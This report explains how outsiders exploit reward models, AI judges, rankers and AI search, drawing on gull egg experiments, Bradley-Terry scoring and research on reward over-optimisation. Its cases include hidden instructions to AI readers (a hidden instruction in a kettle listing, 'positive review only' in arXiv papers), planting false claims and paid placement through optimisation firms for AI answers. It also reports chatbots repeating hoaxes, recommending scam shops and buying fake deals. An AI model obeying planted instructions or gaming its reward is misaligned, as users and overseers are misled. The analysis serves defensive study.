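# Content written by outsiders to exploit reward models, AI judges and AI rankings

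## How learned scorers work and why outsiders can exploit them

Companies now use AI models to score text in bulk, for example to grade a chatbot's answers, order search results, screen job applications or pick the web pages that automated answers draw on. Each of these models is a *scorer*, meaning a model that assigns a score, a preference or a rank to content. A modern scorer learns its rules from examples, very often records of which of two texts somebody preferred, and nobody writes those rules down in full.

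An *outside optimiser* is a person or firm that shapes content or feedback to get a high score from a model they don't run. A publisher may do this to gain readers, a seller to gain customers and a job applicant to get an interview. Much of this work is harmless, since one way to score well is to write a better page. Problems arise from *over-rewarded features*, properties of a text that raise its score by more than they raise the quality the model's operator set out to measure. An author who finds one can use it heavily and outscore better work.

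Biologists found the same weakness in animals long before anyone built a learned scorer. They used the term *supernormal stimulus* for an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved.

### Tinbergen's birds and their artificial eggs

The idea comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that an animal's innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignores the rest even when the animal can see it. Gulls will sit on many objects other than eggs, provided they are rounded. A robin defending its territory attacks a bundle of red breast feathers but leaves alone a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more keenly than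 a real but dead female with a flat one.

If a bird sits on an egg because of a few cues, an experimenter can exaggerate those cues. Tinbergen did this with plaster eggs, varying their size, colour and markings. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett describes birds that lay small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue dummies with black polka dots, some so large that the birds kept sliding off.

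Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, took the egg work furthest. He decorated about two hundred fake eggs, carried them to a gull colony on Terschelling and watched which ones the gulls rolled back into the nest. The full results came out in 1982, and Delius (1984) summarises them in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*. The fake eggs ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, and the gulls were more likely to retrieve larger ones. They also had a weaker, competing preference for the normal size, which the Groningen group attributed to fear of the largest fakes. The gulls preferred green backgrounds to brown ones, although brown is close to the most common colour of their own eggs. More speckles, smaller speckles and stronger contrast also made retrieval more likely. Each property added to the effect, so the group could combine them in a single fake egg. The gulls clearly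 preferred a green, densely speckled fake, half as large again as a real egg, to real eggs.

*Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page, gives a simpler account, in which the gulls cared about size and rounded shape and hardly at all about dots or colour. The review is probably more reliable because it rests on the detailed tests, though Delius also found much that was arbitrary in the test protocols. In both accounts, the gulls cared about size.

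The most famous supernormal stimulus is a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its tip. Gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, and in 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that the rod drew more pecking than the bill itself. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, notes that the rod looks quite unlike a gull's head. The neighbouring experiments call for some caution. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) found that Tinbergen's original counts for the spot's colour had favoured black over red, and that he had adjusted the figures later. That problem does not affect the result for the rod.

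A biology textbook from Macmillan gives the usual explanation for why evolution left this gap. Many birds respond most strongly to the largest round object available, even a soccer ball. Selection favoured geese that recovered large eggs, and because no goose ever laid an egg the size of a soccer ball, lacking an upper limit never put a goose at a disadvantage. Ross-Smith describes two other possibilities. The preference may be an accident of how the animal's senses work, or it may have evolved for another purpose, such as finding red food, and then carried over to other things.

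This response also has a learned version, which matters more for AI. When an animal is trained to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one along some scale, such as the wavelength of a light, it often responds most strongly to a new stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift, and some researchers regard it and the supernormal response as essentially one phenomenon. Developers train many scorers on contrasts too, and the animal's contrast taught it a direction that it follows past anything in its experience.

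### The scorers and the people who write for them

A *reward model* scores answers to help train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers first collect *preference data*, which records which of two or more outputs people or models preferred, and train the reward model to give the preferred output a higher score. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards the answers that scored well. Nearly all the answers a reward model scores therefore come from its developers' own language models. Outsiders write many of the prompts, and in some systems they cast the votes that become preference data, so their opportunities to exploit a reward model come mostly through training.

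An *AI judge* is a language model used to grade, compare or screen content. AI judges are popular largely because setting one up can take only a paragraph of instructions. The people whose work it judges usually have a stake in the verdict: an applicant whose CV goes through a screening tool, an author whose paper is under review, a developer whose chatbot is competing for a place on a leaderboard. Even if no one has trained the judge for its particular task, developers typically tune the underlying language model on preference data, so its verdicts will probably favor some of the same over-rewarded features.

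A *ranker* is a model that orders documents or products for a query. Search engines and online shops used learned rankers long before chatbots existed, training them on clicks and paid raters' judgements. Publishers and sellers write almost all of the text these rankers score, and they know that a high rank is worth money.

A *generative engine*, such as Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, is a search system in which a language model reads retrieved pages and writes one answer. A ranker first retrieves candidate pages, and the language model then chooses which of them to use, cite or recommend. A page can pass one of these selections and fail the other. Outsiders write the pages, and the reader may see only the finished answer, with little sign of which pages the engine left out.

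*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) means editing content so that search engines show it more prominently, and *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means the same for generative engines. Neither term implies cheating. Some edits, such as a clear title or an up-to-date price, help the reader as well as the ranking. Others, such as adding empty statistics, help only the ranking, and the same consultant may sell both kinds as optimisation.

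### How comparisons turn into a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, such as taste tests. Give text A the score sA and text B the score sB. Then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Each text's chance of being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a chance of about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. RankNet, an influential ranker that Microsoft researchers described in 2005, used the same curve, and chess ratings use it on another scale.

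Training runs the formula backwards. Annotators supply the winners, and the algorithm looks for scores that would have made those wins likely. Consider a simple scorer that adds up weighted features. For each pair, the algorithm works out the probability P that the current scores give to the actual winner. It then moves the weight on each feature in proportion to

(1 − P) × (amount of the feature in the winner − amount in the loser)

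Suppose the winning answer cites two sources, the losing answer cites one, and the scorer rates the pair as even. This pair raises the weight on citations by 0.5 × 1, times a small step size. A pair that the scorer already gets right with confidence barely changes the weight, because 1 − P is close to zero. A pair in which the answer with fewer citations won lowers the weight. Training settles where these changes cancel out. A neural network has no such list of features, but training similarly makes its score depend on whatever tends to separate winners from losers.

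Outsiders can exploit a learned scorer when it rewards a feature that merely accompanied quality in its training data. Careful writers tend to cite sources, for example, so answers with citations win more often in that data. The scorer can't directly measure the care that went into an answer, so it learns to reward the citations. This is reasonable as long as new texts resemble the old ones. But an outsider who notices that citations raise scores can add far more of them than any training example contained, without taking the same care. The scorer still rewards them as before, although the link between citations and quality depended on how earlier writers behaved.

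The weight can also go wrong in other ways. The 2023 survey *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* sorts reward model failures into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation. Roughly, these mean that the model's form cannot express what people want, that the preferences themselves are unclear, or that the model fits its training data but errs on new cases. The citation example is a case of misgeneralisation. If the annotators had themselves overvalued citations, the fault would be in the data, and a scorer that reproduced their choices perfectly would reproduce the fault too. An outsider can exploit either fault without knowing which one it is.

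### A padded page beats an honest one

Some arithmetic shows how little it takes. Let the scorer follow the rule

score = quality + 0.2 × feature

The quality term covers whatever the scorer measures correctly. The 0.2 is the excess credit it gives for each unit of some feature, such as the number of statistics in the text. An honest page with quality 3 and feature 1 scores 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. A padded page with quality 2, because the padding has crowded out useful material, and feature 8 scores 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the padded page's 0.4 lead means it wins about 60% of comparisons. On quality alone, the honest page would have led by 1 and won about 73%.

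Ranking makes this worse for the honest page, because sorting by score always puts the padded page above it, even when the padded page scores only slightly higher.

Suppose the texts in the training data had between 0 and 2 units of the feature. The feature then adds at most 0.4 to a score, so it can reverse the order of two texts only if their quality differs by less than 0.4. A developer who tests the scorer on more data of the same kind will see a few mistakes, all between texts of similar quality, and may reasonably conclude that the scorer works. But a text with 8 units can outscore a text with one unit that is up to 1.4 points better in quality. High accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will rank texts correctly when people are trying to exploit it.

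This example assumes that the score rises in a straight line, which favors the padder. If the training data stop at 2 units, a neural network's score may keep rising, level off or drop by 8 units. Ross-Smith similarly describes supernormal preferences as directional but not necessarily open-ended, which fits the gulls' partial retreat from the largest eggs. Operators have to measure whether a given scorer has an upper limit for length, statistics or a confident tone.

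### Preferences, hidden instructions and false claims

People often use "gaming the AI" to describe practices that need different remedies, such as the various ways a kettle seller might use a listing to influence an AI shopping assistant.

The seller may notice that the assistant ranks listings higher when they contain expert quotations and exact figures, and fill the listing with both. This is *exploiting a preference*. Every sentence in the listing could be true. The assistant compares the listing with its rivals in the usual way, but overrates it.

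Or the seller may add white text on a white background, telling any AI system to recommend this kettle first. This is a *hidden instruction*, text meant to command the model that reads it, and a form of prompt injection. It works only if the model treats text from a web page as an instruction from its user, which is a separate weakness from scoring statistics too highly. A ranker that only outputs a number does not follow instructions, although the extra words may still change the number.

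Or the seller may write that the kettle won a safety award that does not exist. This is *planting a false claim*. The assistant's preferences may be sound, since a kettle with a real safety award would deserve a higher place, but it wrongly believes the award is real.

An operator can usually tell these cases apart by editing a suspicious page and rescoring it after each edit. The operator first removes any sentence addressed to the model. If the page loses its advantage, the advantage came from a command. Otherwise, the operator checks the remaining claims against an independent record and removes the false ones. If the page keeps its advantage after both edits, and a careful reader would not rate it so highly, the scorer is probably over-rewarding some feature of the page.

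The right remedy depends on which weakness the content exploits. Better separation between instructions and content addresses hidden commands but not padding. Fact-checking can catch a made-up award, though it will pass statistics that are true and irrelevant. Only changing how the scorer weighs evidence, or how the operator uses its scores, addresses the scorer's preference for padding and irrelevant statistics.

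Real pages mix these practices. An invented statistic is a false claim, but it also adds to a feature the scorer over-rewards, so an operator who counts it under only one heading will underestimate the other problem. Exploited preferences are the hardest of the three to police because the text may break no rule. It can be accurate, visible and addressed to human readers, yet contain far too much of a feature the scorer over-rewards.

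### Goodhart's law and reward over-optimisation

The general problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to break down once officials used them to guide monetary policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In machine learning, the best-known exploitation of a learned scorer happens during training and involves no outsider. Training steadily pushes a language model to raise its reward-model score, which may lead to answers that score well but are bad. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when they mean a particular trick.

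Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Paying people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

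The researchers also found formulas for the fall. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from those the language model gave at the start. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. There the gold score followed

d × (α − β × d)

where α reflects the early gains and β the speed at which they run out. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and past that point more optimisation makes the answers worse. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the gold score followed d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models, and reward models with more training data, held up better. The models were small by the standards of 2026 and the judge was artificial, so the exact curves are now mainly of historical interest.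 The pattern they describe, in which a little pressure on an imperfect score helps and a lot of it hurts, remains the standard picture.

Outsiders optimise against the same kind of imperfect score as a training run, but with poorer feedback, which should make them less dangerous in this respect. A training run can use the exact reward for millions of answers, while a publisher sees only a ranking or a change in traffic, often days after an edit. Publishers can also test edits on a public model, though the results may not carry over.

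A developer can keep d small by stopping a training run before the peak, or by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the language model drifts from its starting point. But no operator can set d for web publishers, who can stray as far from ordinary prose as they like. They stop when straying further no longer benefits them, which may be far from the point where it starts to harm readers.

Over-optimisation in training makes a language model's writing worse for everyone who uses it, while an outside optimiser who pushes one page up a ranking harms competitors and readers of that list. But both exploit the same errors in the scorer, so an operator can learn about one from the other. If a language model started padding its answers during training, outsiders can probably profit from padding too. A training run without such problems is weaker evidence that outsiders can't exploit the scorer,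 because people will try things that a language model held close to its starting point never writes.

### How far the comparison with birds goes

The comparison holds up well for the basic mechanism. A gull judges an egg by adding up a handful of cues, with no firm upper limit for some of them. A scorer that learned from comparisons can fail in the same way, for much the same reason. The effect also appears in learned models unrelated to ranking. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) worked with a model that predicts brain-scan responses to pictures. They altered an image in thousands of small steps, each chosen to raise the predicted activity of a brain area that responds to faces. The resulting images had eye-like regions, nose ridges and jaw outlines. The best of them reached a predicted activity of 0.34, compared with 0.08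 for a photograph of a real face. The test involved no human brains, so the result concerns the model rather than the visual cortex. That makes it more useful here, because outside optimisers also face a model.

The comparison with animals fails most clearly on correction. Evolution needs many generations to change which eggs gulls prefer. The operator of a scorer can collect padded pages, mark them as losers and retrain, and under the update rule each such pair lowers the weight on padding. Individual animals can also adjust a little. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, and Tinbergen reported work on a cichlid fish in which a male raised alone would court a silvery ball, while males raised among their own kind never courted any dummy. But experience can also strengthen the wrong preference. According to Delius, gulls that had been sitting on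 peculiar dummies later preferred to retrieve those same dummies, as long as no strong inborn preference interfered. Similarly, retraining a scorer helps only if the new examples are labelled correctly.

Meaningless text is another limit of the comparison with supernormal stimuli. A supernormal egg is still recognisably an egg, with its features exaggerated. A computer search against a scorer can instead end in a string of characters that exaggerates nothing a human reader would recognise but may still raise the score, although fluent persuasion transfers between rankers better than such strings do. Bladon and Bent saw a hint of both effects in a single picture. When they allowed colour, the search kept the face but covered it with a fine pink and teal texture, which raised the prediction without looking like part of any face. The boundary is not perfectly sharp in biology either, since a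 striped red rod looks little like a gull. Still, an operator who looks only for exaggerated versions of good writing will miss some of what can raise a score.

Barrett points out that animals meet supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, and an experimenter gains nothing from the animal's mistake. Outside optimisers do gain from a scorer's mistakes, which makes them more like cuckoos. Cuckoo chicks have large, colourful gapes and intense begging calls that affect the host parents more strongly than the hosts' own chicks do. But these exaggerated signals don't work on every species. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment that played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not bring more food, and the males brought less. A feature that raises a page's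 score with one scorer may likewise have no effect on another scorer, or lower the page's score.

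## Documented cases in AI search and shopping advice

In most of the public cases, somebody planted a false claim on a web page and a generative engine repeated it. It is usually harder to tell why the engine used that page. There may have been no other page on the subject, or the claim may have appeared on so many pages that it looked like common knowledge. Or the engine may have selected the planted page over better ones because of its wording or the site that hosted it.

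An AI that picks a planted page resembles a gull choosing a giant egg only if it prefers the page for its wording or host. Showing such a preference requires comparing the planted page with an honest competitor or with a plain version of the same page. Reporters rarely do this, so the cause of several well-known cases remains uncertain.

### Subjects nobody else had written about

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, got several chatbots to call him a champion hot-dog eater. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he had received a tip that a single blog post could change what AI tools said about people. He tried it by posting an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm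 a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. It described an invented South Dakota championship and put Germain ahead of rivals who were either fictional or fellow journalists who had agreed to appear. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

The answers later changed. Gizmodo found that Google now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When prodded, the AI Overview mentioned fabricated blog posts about such a reporter but did not link to Germain's page or his BBC report. ChatGPT also appeared to have stopped crediting him. These may be narrow fixes for a famous example, so operators should test with a new invented claim to check whether the weakness remains.

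BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* attributes the problem to "data voids", meaning subjects on which there are few reliable pages. That is almost certainly the main cause in this case, since nobody but Germain had ranked technology journalists by their hot-dog eating. Claude's answer shows that an engine can face such a gap without repeating the claim. Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free". Even if that figure is right, it may not reflect how they handle obscure questions, which would barely affect an average over all searches.

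Manipulating AI answers seems harder when a subject has already been widely reported. PPC Land (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a company that wanted ChatGPT to stop saying it was from China. Its consultant, Evan Bailyn of the marketing firm First Page Sage, failed because major news outlets had already reported the company's origins. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Journal that the less information a model already has about a subject, the easier it is to sway.

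In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in China invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" that supposedly reduced cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7%, and credited the figure to a fictional institute. They checked that ten AI search tools had no information about it. In April 2026 they posted an article about it on each of nine public sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited their articles, including all four tools that mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity.

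The researchers used the same method to plant articles about an imaginary keyboard and about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each topic reached only three tools. Of the four English-web tools, none cited the keyboard articles and only Perplexity cited the ones about programmers. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that these two topics mostly failed.

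The researchers also ran a second round with ten new inventions, including a snack shop, a toy and a photography project. Nine of them each appeared in the answers of three to eight tools. The tenth, an aroma storage box whose name the tools seem to have misread, appeared in none. So planting an invented topic works more often than the first round on English-web tools suggests, at least for someone who doesn't need every tool to pick it up.

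An engine can also cite a page without repeating what is on it. For the first round, the researchers counted each tool's answers from the day it first cited a planted article:

| Planted topic | Tools that cited it | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Junior programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
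| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The weak result for programmers' jobs fits the idea that planted pages do best where they have no competition, since people had already written a great deal about that topic. The keyboard and the protocol were both fictional, but a shopper's question about keyboards also brings up real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so they could not isolate a single cause.

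The experiment also doesn't show whether the writing helped. Every article followed a template with short paragraphs, at least four subheadings, a question-and-answer section and at least three authority cues, such as statistics or attributed quotations. Engines may well over-reward some of these features, but the researchers posted no plain articles for comparison.

They compared sites by posting two matching articles about each of five obscure travel destinations, one on a site that the tools often cited and one on a site that they seldom or never cited. The article on the often-cited site was always the first to appear in an answer. Getting a mention took 20 posts on the most successful of the other sites, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got none within a week. The tools may give more weight to certain sites, or they may collect new pages from them sooner. Germain's page succeeded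 on a personal website, so a popular host helps but isn't essential.

The researchers reported their findings to the operators of all ten tools. Six operators, including those of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, was still citing the planted articles about the protocol four days after the researchers deleted them.

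### Invented products in crowded markets

A gap is a less convincing explanation when a planted product has many real competitors. On 15 March 2026, consumer rights day, an exposé in China revealed that AI tools had recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), reports that a company entered the imaginary wristband into a commercial GEO system, which generated several promotional articles and posted them online. When users asked for a health wristband afterwards, some AI tools recommended it.

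The newspaper also describes a little-known liquor brand that used small websites to announce that it had the highest overall score of any Chinese liquor, ahead of the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI tools then listed it among the country's top ten.

Many pages already discuss real wristbands and famous liquors, so the planted articles presumably had competition. They may have won because they answered the question directly, with rankings and exact scores, a format that engines may over-reward, or because there were several of them. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the newspaper that a claim is more likely to look like consensus when many pages repeat it in a tidy format, apparently from many sources. His explanation involves both repetition and format, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each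 contributed. An operator could test this by rerunning the question with one planted article instead of several, and then with the scores and rankings removed.

The Beijing Youth Daily found that by June the exposé had made more people aware of the trade without ending it. Sellers now called their service "source management" instead of promising to influence a model's answers. Some engines had become more selective about sources. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told the newspaper that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, treats accounts without news credentials as high-risk sources. This might explain why DeepSeek cited none of the Fudan team's articles in either round, though nobody has tested this.

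Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a similar case that emerged in the United States in September, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Again, a lack of pages about deodorant cannot explain this. ConsumerAffairs reported the same month that AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs in a test by the marketing agency Fractl. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often a typical model would recommend the company.

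AI tools may hold pages to a low standard when choosing sources for product questions. BGR cites a December 2025 study by Ahrefs, a marketing firm, which found that ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time when asked for recommendations. Ahrefs rated about a third of these sources as low-authority. Nearly 80% of the cited blog posts had been updated that year, which BGR takes as evidence that recency mattered more than accuracy. That would follow only if the pages ChatGPT didn't cite were generally older.

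### Repetition and false agreement

The clearest case of AI search repeating a false story is a hoax that Reddit users had invented by late June 2026, in which Vice President JD Vance bit President Donald Trump and gave him rabies. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, describes how fake posts, screenshots and a bogus website helped the story get past the filters of AI search engines. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the search engine DuckDuckGo showed an AI summary stating that Trump had died of rabies. The article links such efforts to r/poison, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI systems.

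Even for someone as heavily covered as Trump, reliable sources may not address a specific claim, because news outlets seldom report that a president does not have rabies. The hoaxers filled that gap and made their answer look corroborated. It's unclear whether one post would have been enough.

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, an article for the news site 404 Media, reports that they did so because companies selling these products had been covertly posting in the group so that chatbots would pick up the posts.

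This is good evidence of an attempt, since moderators see far more of a group's posts than outsiders do, but it doesn't show that any chatbot's answer changed. The moderators also mentioned a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use, so companies may not have written all of the unwanted posts. If the campaign worked, it probably relied on repetition and Reddit's standing as a source. Liu and colleagues found that Google AI and Grok cited Reddit more than any other site. The ban may have protected chatbot users, but it also stopped members who had nothing to sell from discussing the subject.

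In September 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* reported that Israeli specialists had uncovered a campaign by scammers to get false contact details into AI platforms. The campaign used generative engine optimization (GEO) methods intended to make models favour particular sources and present them as reliable. The scammers' intent doesn't prove that models have a preference these methods can exploit. A false number may also appear because a company has made its real one hard to find.

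### Fake shops

In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy each brand and whether it had regional websites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

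Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Podqi counted an answer as risky if it mentioned a shop that impersonated a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits or an abandoned domain, even with a warning. About 9% of all answers were risky. Of these, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper, so the chatbots recommended a risky site in roughly 5% of all answers. In one of them, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

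These figures measure how often chatbots send shoppers to risky sites, not how often scammers manipulate chatbots. Some of the errors involve no manipulation. An abandoned domain may have nobody promoting it, and chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* suggests that manipulation is becoming a more common cause. The security company finds that wrong citations increasingly come from current web pages, and it expects attackers to rely more on GEO than on registering addresses that chatbots tend to invent. Netcraft and Podqi both sell protection against such threats, so they benefit if the problem looks serious.

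A shortage of genuine pages probably explains much of Podqi's result. Risky addresses appeared in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional sites. They also appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. Genuine pages are likely to be scarcer for small brands and regional shops, but scammers may also target small brands, and Podqi's counts don't show how much each factor contributes.

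The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, but two rounds in one month are too few to distinguish an improvement from ordinary variation. Google and OpenAI replied that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate.

An investigation by Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that after Russell & Bromley disappeared as an independent retailer, scammers built copies of its website, and links to them appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, the researchers suspected "AI poisoning". The retailer's disappearance may be enough to explain those links, but it can't explain a similar case reported by TechSpot, in which ChatGPT linked to copies of the website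 of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that is still trading.

The losses may grow as chatbots start to place orders themselves. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. The test was staged, so it is weak evidence of how often such purchases happen in practice.

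### The firms that sell placement

A business can now pay to appear in AI answers. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues found 13 firms that offered this service, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Entry prices ran from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese market and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. Most of the firms offered to write content and monitor AI answers, and fewer offered to place posts across many websites.

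Bailyn described his method to the Wall Street Journal. According to PPC Land's account, his company puts what he calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, typically ones that his other clients own. Several company blogs calling a client's hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica" can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first answer to a question about the best hot tub for sciatica. Bailyn says chatbots look for superlatives such as "top performer". If he is right, that is a learned preference. But his method also repeats the claim across many sites and targets a question that few independent reviewers have answered, so his successes don't show that the superlatives matter.

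OpenAI and Google replied to the Journal in general terms. OpenAI said that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources. Google said that its AI features rely on search rankings that it has hardened for years against tricks such as keyword stuffing. Checks for keyword stuffing may not catch ten readable blog posts that praise a hot tub.

Chinese sellers work in a similar way. Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for an industry alliance in Beijing, told the Beijing Youth Daily that a seller first agrees with the client which AI tools to target, then lists likely questions and search terms, and plans the articles and where to post them. One seller said that his firm used paid news websites, which influence the models more, and cheaper self-publishing accounts for material that news sites would reject. The buyers are often small or new brands that can't afford large advertising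 campaigns. Makers of health products, cosmetics and other high-margin goods are also keen buyers.

The Fudan researchers paid a seller $14 to promote PedoSAT, an imaging technique they had made up, to see what a small budget could buy. Within 28 minutes, the seller had published 13 posts on five Chinese websites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up details that no tool had produced before the purchase. The researchers present this as a single case, and it probably worked because nobody else had written about PedoSAT.

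Some people in the trade doubt that special techniques do much for real brands. Dan Houy closed his tracking tool, Lorelight, in October 2025 after concluding that the brands AI tools mentioned most had good content, strong reputations and coverage in authoritative publications. This is consistent with the PedoSAT result, since reputation may decide the answer when much has been written about a brand, even though a few cheap posts are enough when nothing else exists. Aleyda Solis, the founder of an SEO agency, complained that the Journal had not distinguished firms that help deserving brands appear from those that promote undeserving ones. The distinction is fair, although both kinds of firm may show clients the same evidence of success.

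That evidence is usually a comparison of answers before and after the work. According to Wang, the seller asks an AI tool a question, notes that the brand is missing from the answer, publishes the content, and asks again. If the brand now appears with the expected description, the seller considers the job basically delivered. More careful sellers also check whether the brand still appears when they rephrase the question.

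A single before-and-after check is weak evidence because AI answers vary so much on their own. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that, in a study of 1,800 requests to Google AI Overviews in July 2026, the answers to two identical requests on the same day shared only about two thirds of their cited pages. (AEO, or answer engine optimisation, is another name for GEO.) ConsumerAffairs reports that about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice.

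Suppose a brand appears in 40% of answers to a question, and the seller's work changes nothing. The chance that the brand is absent from the first check and present in the second is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If the seller checks ten such questions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one shows this apparent success is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. A client who sees only the best example would therefore learn almost nothing from it.

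A better test is to ask each question many times before and after the seller promotes a brand, and to do the same for similar brands the seller has not promoted. PedoSAT needed less checking because the technique did not exist, so it had almost no chance of appearing in an answer before the seller posted about it.

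## Documented cases in peer review, hiring, advertising and leaderboards

AI judges increasingly assess scientific papers, job applications and adverts before a person sees them, or in place of a person. Researchers can establish what changed a score more easily here than in AI search, because they can submit two versions of a paper that differ only in some of the text and compare the scores. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a trick got a real paper accepted or a real applicant hired, because conferences and employers seldom explain individual decisions.

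### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a public site where researchers post work before formal review, contained instructions for AI tools to give a good review, hidden in white or microscopic type. Most of the papers were in computer science, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries.

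Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the AI's review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. The same searches on four other preprint sites found none.

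The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) explains that arXiv lets anyone download a paper's source file and keeps old versions, which exposed authors who forgot to delete an instruction. The count of eighteen is a minimum, because an author who put the text only in the copy sent to a conference would have left no public trace. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. One author told the blog that the idea came from a post on X.

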